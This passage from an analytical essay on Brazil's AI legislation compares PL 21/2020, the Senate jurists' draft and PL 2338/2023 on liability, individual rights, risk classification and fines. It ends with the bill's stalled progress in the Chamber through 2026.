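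TozziniFreire Advogados instead wanted to delete the rights to know the operator's identity and the general criteria, leaving only the right to be told that one is dealing with an AI system. The firm thought naming the operator might violate privacy and data protection. That could be true when an individual runs a system alone, but it is a poor reason to withhold the name of a company such as a bank.

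The two sides also disagreed about audits. Sarlet and colleagues proposed that outside specialists, bound by confidentiality agreements, examine systems that pose a relevant risk to fundamental rights. TozziniFreire Advogados opposed even authorising audits by law, fearing they would expose trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements reduce that risk but don't remove it. The firm's concern justifies limiting who sees the code and penalising leaks, but it hardly justifies ruling out inspection of a system that may be violating people's rights.

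### Liability when nobody can prove fault

Sarlet and colleagues accepted that the Chamber text's preference for fault-based liability could encourage companies to manage their systems well. But they objected that an injured person may be unable to prove negligence, and so receive nothing, if nobody can see how a system reached a result or if trade secrets prevent anyone from looking.

They proposed strict liability where no specific statute supplied a rule. This would give companies a reason to open their systems to inspection, because those that did could keep the fault-based rule. But the drafting is inconsistent. One clause withdraws the preference for fault whenever there is opacity or a trade secret, while another refers to opacity that prevents an assessment of fault. Most commercial AI involves some trade secret, so the first clause would make strict liability the normal rule.

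Silva and colleagues went further and called the liability provisions "at once inconsistent and harmful". They argued that if companies do not pay for their systems' errors, the people harmed will, and that in a country as unequal as Brazil these people are often already vulnerable. They wanted strict liability for companies and institutions according to their role in the supply chain. Employees, programmers and individual users would be liable only for fault, which would have protected the bank clerk whom PL 5051 might have made liable as the program's "supervisor".

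Silva and colleagues also wrote that the bill did not specify when each liability rule applied or which was the default. They overlooked article 6, which made fault the default but kept strict liability for consumer relations in paragraph 3. The article's exception for other laws would probably also have preserved the Civil Code's strict liability for inherently risky activities, which Sarlet and colleagues name in their redraft. The preference for fault would have mattered more to, for example, a job applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects, since the applicant is not the employer's customer.

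The same submission contains a better argument against paragraph 3, although Silva and colleagues do not apply it to that paragraph. They explain that strict liability lets a victim get compensation promptly, and the companies in the chain can then divide the cost among themselves. Paragraph 3 limits each agent's liability to its "effective participation" in the harm. If the bank were responsible for a third of the loan applicant's loss and the developer for the rest, the applicant might have to sue both and establish their shares. To do that, the applicant would need to know how the companies built and used the program, which strict liability is supposed to make unnecessary. Sarlet and colleagues left this limit unchanged in their redraft.

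TozziniFreire Advogados defended the bill's preference for fault-based liability, arguing that the bill aimed to encourage AI development. The firm also found paragraph 3 consistent with the Consumer Protection Code. Fault-based liability may well encourage developers, but partly by leaving some injured people without compensation, and the firm did not explain why those people should bear their own losses.

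### Haste and the wrong version

Salomão and colleagues considered the Chamber's urgency procedure incompatible with the public debate the subject needed. They asked for more hearings, public consultations and a working group. By comparison, the European Commission had received 1,215 contributions before it published its proposal, including 406 from citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, and 160 from civil society. Sarlet and colleagues also recalled that the main concern during the Chamber's deliberations was the lack of broad debate with academics, civil society and others involved.

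Although the Chamber had the bill for almost twenty months, the public had much less time to study the substitute that passed. Salomão and colleagues finished their analysis of the original bill six weeks before the vote. The research group LAPIN, whose recommendations Sarlet and colleagues endorse, published its note on the substitute on 28 September 2021, one day before the Chamber approved it.

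Confusion about the bill's versions lasted well into 2022. In June, TozziniFreire Advogados asked the jurists to delete the definition of the AI impact report, which the Chamber had already removed. The firm also wrote that PL 21/2020 did not address databases and copyright, although article 5 contains an exception for both. These mistakes by a large law firm that supported the bill suggest that critics had a point about the speed of the process.

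Despite their concern about consultation, Sarlet and colleagues proposed deleting the requirement in article 6 that authorities consult the public before adopting rules on AI. They wrote that such consultations were democratic but not feasible for a technology that changes so quickly, an argument the deputies could also have used to defend hurrying the bill through the Chamber.

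## How the jurists' draft differed, and what became of the bills

Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, set up the commission of jurists on 17 February 2022 to help senators write one substitute for the three bills. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) lists the commission's 18 members. One of them, Bruno Bioni, had already spoken at a Chamber hearing on PL 21/2020, and another, Fabricio da Mota Alves, had told the Senate in 2021 that general principles were not enough. In April and May the commission heard more than 50 speakers, including Kaufman, Spíndola, Conca and Vainzof. It held a seminar with foreign experts in June, received 102 written submissions, and delivered its draft on 6 December.

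Cueva passed no judgement on the earlier bills, either when he opened the hearings or when he delivered the draft. At the opening, he asked the speakers how, if at all, the law should define AI, and whether it should regulate the technology from its design onwards or only the risks that automated decisions create for individuals. He also asked what legislators should do about a technology still far from mature (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). The Chamber had answered that last question by leaving most rules for later. The commission wrote the rules into its draft and gave a regulator the power to update some of them. When he delivered the draft, Cueva called it a balance that would "regulate without suffocating" (Senado Federal, *Discurso Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

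### What the draft added

The draft has 45 articles, compared with ten in the Chamber text. It places its duties on two kinds of "AI agent", suppliers and operators. A supplier develops or commissions a system to put on the market or use in its own services. An operator uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. In the loan example, the bank is the operator and the clerk is neither, so the draft avoids PL 5051's uncertainty about the "supervisor".

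| | PL 5051/2019 | PL 872/2021 | Chamber text of PL 21/2020 | Jurists' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rights | None specified | None specified | Three limited rights to information | Information, explanation, challenge, human review, correction of bias (arts. 5–12) |
| Risk assessment before use | None | None | None | Supplier classifies every system (art. 13) |
| Banned uses | No list, but AI may never decide alone | None | None | Harmful manipulation and state social scoring; limits on police biometrics (arts. 14–15) |
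| High-risk uses | No list | No list | No list; authorities judge each case | 14 uses (art. 17) |
| Impact assessment | None | None | None | Compulsory for high-risk systems (arts. 22–26) |
| Liability | Falls on the "supervisor" | No rule | Future rules should prefer fault; strict liability stays for consumers | Strict for high-risk systems, presumed fault for others (arts. 27–29) |
| Supervision | No body | No body | Existing sector bodies | Central authority, coordinating with sector bodies (arts. 32–34) |
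| Fines | None | None | None | Up to R$50 million per infraction; for companies, also at most 2% of turnover (art. 36) |

The rights in articles 8 to 10 cover an AI system's recommendations and predictions as well as its decisions. This closes the gap that let a company avoid article 20 of the LGPD by having a clerk approve the program's output. The loan applicant could ask which data the program had used and where they came from, find the other person's defaults among them and have the record corrected. The bank would have to reply free of charge within 15 days, or 30 in a complex case.

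Article 11 requires a person to make the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse or could endanger life. This limits PL 5051's rule on human decisions to the gravest cases, but the rule works worst in some of those, because the machine must act before a person could decide. Spíndola's pacemaker is one example, and a self-driving car that needs to brake is another. Article 17 treats self-driving cars as a permitted high-risk use, so the commission can hardly have meant to forbid them, but article 11 has no exception for them.

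The commission replaced the Chamber's recommendation on discrimination with a ban. Article 12 forbids systems that may cause direct or indirect discrimination, and the draft takes its definitions from the Inter-American Convention against Racism. Discrimination is indirect when an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification. The lender whose model refuses black applicants more often would therefore have to justify the criteria behind the difference, even if nobody intended it. The ban covers any system that "may" discriminate, so it goes further than Sarlet and colleagues had asked and is open to TozziniFreire Advogados' objection that no algorithm is free of bias. The duties in article 20 are easier to meet because they require developers to take measures against bias without requiring a perfect result.

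### Who decides what is risky

Before a system goes on the market, its supplier must assess it and record its level of risk. Suppliers have an incentive to choose a lower level. The regulator can reclassify a system and penalise a false assessment, but suppliers must notify the regulator only about systems they have classed as high-risk, so it would often learn of a wrongly classified system only after someone complained.

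The list in article 17 limits this problem, since a supplier cannot easily deny that its software screens job applicants. The 14 uses are:

- critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services;
- credit scoring, emergency services, the justice system and health care;
- self-driving vehicles and biometric identification;
- criminal investigation, the analysis of crime data, administrative investigations and border control.

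The regulator can add to the list based on nine criteria, such as how many people are affected, how reversible the harm is and how hard the system is to inspect. ICNL had criticised the Chamber text for lacking such criteria.

The commission's draft requires documentation, automatic logs, tests and controls on training data for high-risk systems. Vainzof had asked for almost the same duties. Suppliers and operators must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, update it throughout the system's life and publish its conclusions, apart from trade secrets. Bismarck's bill required an impact report only if the government requested one. The commission's version is closer to the PT amendment that the Chamber rejected on the floor.

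Article 14 bans three practices: subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, the exploitation of vulnerable groups to the same end, and universal scoring of citizens by the state where it is illegitimate or disproportionate. Article 15 covers continuous biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare every passing face with a police database. Police could use it only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation, to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, to find victims or missing people, or to respond to a crime in progress.

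The threshold would admit many ordinary investigations, since simple theft carries up to four years in prison in Brazil. But requiring a judge's authorisation is restrictive when a crime is in progress, because the crime will usually be over before a judge can review the request.

### Liability, the regulator and fines

Under article 27, suppliers and operators are strictly liable for harm from high-risk or banned systems and are presumed to be at fault for harm from other systems. In Parentoni and colleagues' example of the self-driving car and the plastic bag, the injured person would not need to prove that anyone was negligent. The supplier could still avoid liability by proving that the harm came solely from the victim, a third party or an external event, but a bag blowing across a road is probably too ordinary to count as an external event.

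However, the draft keeps a weakness of the Chamber text by limiting strict liability to each agent's participation in the harm. The same article requires full compensation but doesn't specify who pays if one agent is insolvent. The rule on presumed fault has no such limit, so someone harmed by a low-risk system could be better off on this point than someone harmed by a high-risk one.

The federal executive would choose the regulator, which could inspect systems, issue rules, hear complaints and impose penalties. The draft does not name a body or set a deadline for choosing one. The regulator would decide how often companies must update their impact assessments, when outsiders must carry them out, how quickly companies must report serious incidents and how to calculate fines. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, had warned at the first hearing that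 many Brazilian laws fail because the regulations needed to apply them are hard to write or poorly understood. The draft faces that risk, although its rights, bans and liability rules could apply without further regulations.

The ceiling on fines is the same as in the LGPD, at 2 per cent of a company's turnover in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infraction. A company with a turnover of R$100 million would risk at most R$2 million. The R$50 million limit applies once turnover passes R$2.5 billion, so a bank with a turnover of R$50 billion would risk at most 0.1 per cent of it. For a company of that size, the regulator's power to suspend the system is the more serious threat.

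### What survived from the older bills

The commission kept parts of the earlier approach. The draft opens with ten foundations and twelve principles, many of them familiar from the three bills. Companies may still write codes of good practice, which count as a sign of good faith when the regulator sets a penalty. Regulatory sandboxes remain, and the central regulator must coordinate with the sector bodies. It must also consult the public and study the likely effects before it makes a rule, as the Chamber text required of public authorities.

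The jurists' draft also kept the copyright exception but added conditions. Article 42 lets research institutions, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries mine texts and data for AI, as long as they do not unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests or compete with the normal exploitation of the works. A later paragraph extends the exception to "other analytical activities" by anyone who has lawful access to the works and does not communicate them to the public. Commercial developers could rely on that paragraph, so the list of institutions is less restrictive than it seems. Like the Chamber text, the draft leaves the courts to decide whether selling licences to AI companies is part of a work's normal exploitation.

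### A rejected job applicant under both texts

Suppose a woman applies for an accounting job at a company that uses screening software from an outside supplier. The software ranks her low because of a two-year gap in her employment, when she was caring for a baby. A recruiter rejects everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications.

Under the Chamber text, she could learn who operates the software, which is probably the company she applied to. If she showed that the software might pose a relevant risk to fundamental rights, she could also ask for its general criteria, subject to trade secrets. She might learn that it considers qualifications, experience and continuity of employment, but not what had counted against her. The text gives her no right to challenge the result. She could try article 20 of the LGPD, but the company would reply that a recruiter had made the decision.

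Compensation would be just as difficult to get. Since she is not the company's customer, she would probably have to prove fault. She could also sue under the existing laws against discrimination at work, if she somehow found out about the employment gap.

Under the jurists' draft, the company would have to tell her before she applied that software screens applications, what it is meant to predict, which categories of personal data it uses and what part people play in the decision. After the rejection, she could ask for the main factors in her case, and the company would have to provide them within 15 days, or 30 if the case was complex. The company might plead trade secrecy. Article 8, which creates this right, has no exception for trade secrets, but article 20 has one for similar information about high-risk systems, so a court might have to decide which article prevails.

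Once she knew about the gap, she could contest the ranking and ask for a human review. The company could refuse the review only by proving it impossible, which is harder than showing it would be expensive. She could also argue indirect discrimination, since a rule against employment gaps disadvantages mothers. The company would then have to justify the rule, for example by showing that the job required recent knowledge of tax law.

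Hiring software is on the high-risk list, so she would not have to prove negligence to claim damages. She would still have to prove her loss and its cause, and with 200 candidates for one post she might well have been rejected anyway. Brazilian courts can compensate for a lost chance, but a small chance would bring little money, and the draft does not entitle her to the job. The draft helps her mainly by letting her learn the reason while there may still be time to correct the result.

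### Too heavy and too European?

Critics usually object that the draft burdens companies too much and that it copies the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2022. The burden is hardest to defend for harmless systems. If a florist uses a program to forecast how many roses to order, the supplier must assess and document the program's risk, and the florist must have "governance structures" for transparency, data and security. The regulator may set lighter conditions for small companies and start-ups, but these businesses would have to wait until it did. The Chamber text's instruction to treat low-risk systems flexibly would have suited the florist better.

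The objection is weaker for high-risk systems. An industry representative had requested most of the duties, and later proposals for a shorter law kept the same structure. After the draft became a bill, Senator Marcos Pontes proposed replacing it with a text of 22 articles, half the length of the jurists' draft. According to *Parecer*, Gomes's (2024) report on the bills, Pontes's text set obligations by level of risk and included a regulator and its own liability chapter. It was much closer to the jurists' draft than to PL 21/2020.

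The banned practices and most of the high-risk uses in the jurists' draft follow the European Commission's 2021 proposal, in places almost phrase by phrase. So does the requirement that human supervisors be aware of the tendency to trust a system too much. Several clauses even use the term *pessoas singulares* for individuals, as the Portuguese version of EU law does, whereas Brazilian statutes and the rest of the draft use *pessoas naturais*.

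The jurists had anticipated the objection, writing in the draft's explanatory note that the proposal was not and should not be a "legal transplant" of foreign rules, because Brazil had its own political, economic and social circumstances. They pointed to structural racism in particular, and to the definitions of discrimination they had taken from the Inter-American convention. Fabro Steibel, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, had recommended the European scale of risk at the first hearing but said Brazil would have to adapt it completely. He gave the example of facial recognition, which raises different problems in a country where racism is more deeply rooted.

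The answer is convincing for about half of the draft. The European proposal of 2021 gave people affected by AI no right to an explanation or to contest a decision, and it had no rules on compensation. In those chapters the jurists built on the LGPD and Brazilian consumer law. The commission adapted the classification of risks less than it implies in its note. It added self-driving cars and a broader category for health care, but otherwise kept most of a list that the European Commission had drawn up for its own market. That does not make the list wrong, since credit scoring and hiring software can harm people in much the same way in Brazil as in Europe.

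### What became of the bills

The commission had written a substitute for the three existing bills, but Pacheco introduced its text in May 2023 as a new bill, PL 2338/2023. Gomes writes that the new bill drew largely on the jurists' draft, and it has the same 45 articles in nine chapters. In August the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, which had ten bills before it by 2024. Gomes was its rapporteur, as he had been for PL 872 in 2021.

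On 10 December 2024 the Senate passed an amended version of PL 2338/2023 and declared the three older bills moot, shelving them without a vote on their merits because it had adopted another text on the subject. So PL 21/2020 never received a vote in the Senate. The senators also amended the jurists' draft to make the data protection authority the coordinator of a national system of regulators, and they replaced its strict liability rule for high-risk systems with references to the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code. The job applicant would keep her right to an explanation, but her claim for damages would again depend largely on the general law.

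Pacheco introduced a new Senate bill instead of a substitute for PL 21/2020, which also gave senators rather than deputies the final decision on amendments. Canziani, who wrote the Chamber's 2021 text, has chaired the Chamber's special committee on the new bill since 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur.

In early June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, hoped for a committee vote by 9 June and a floor vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he postponed the vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta said the deputies were still working on the text and had to talk to the Senate before they could move forward. Talking to the Senate first was sensible, since the senators could undo whatever the deputies changed.

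By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the bill was still before the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it. There was no news of a vote by early December.
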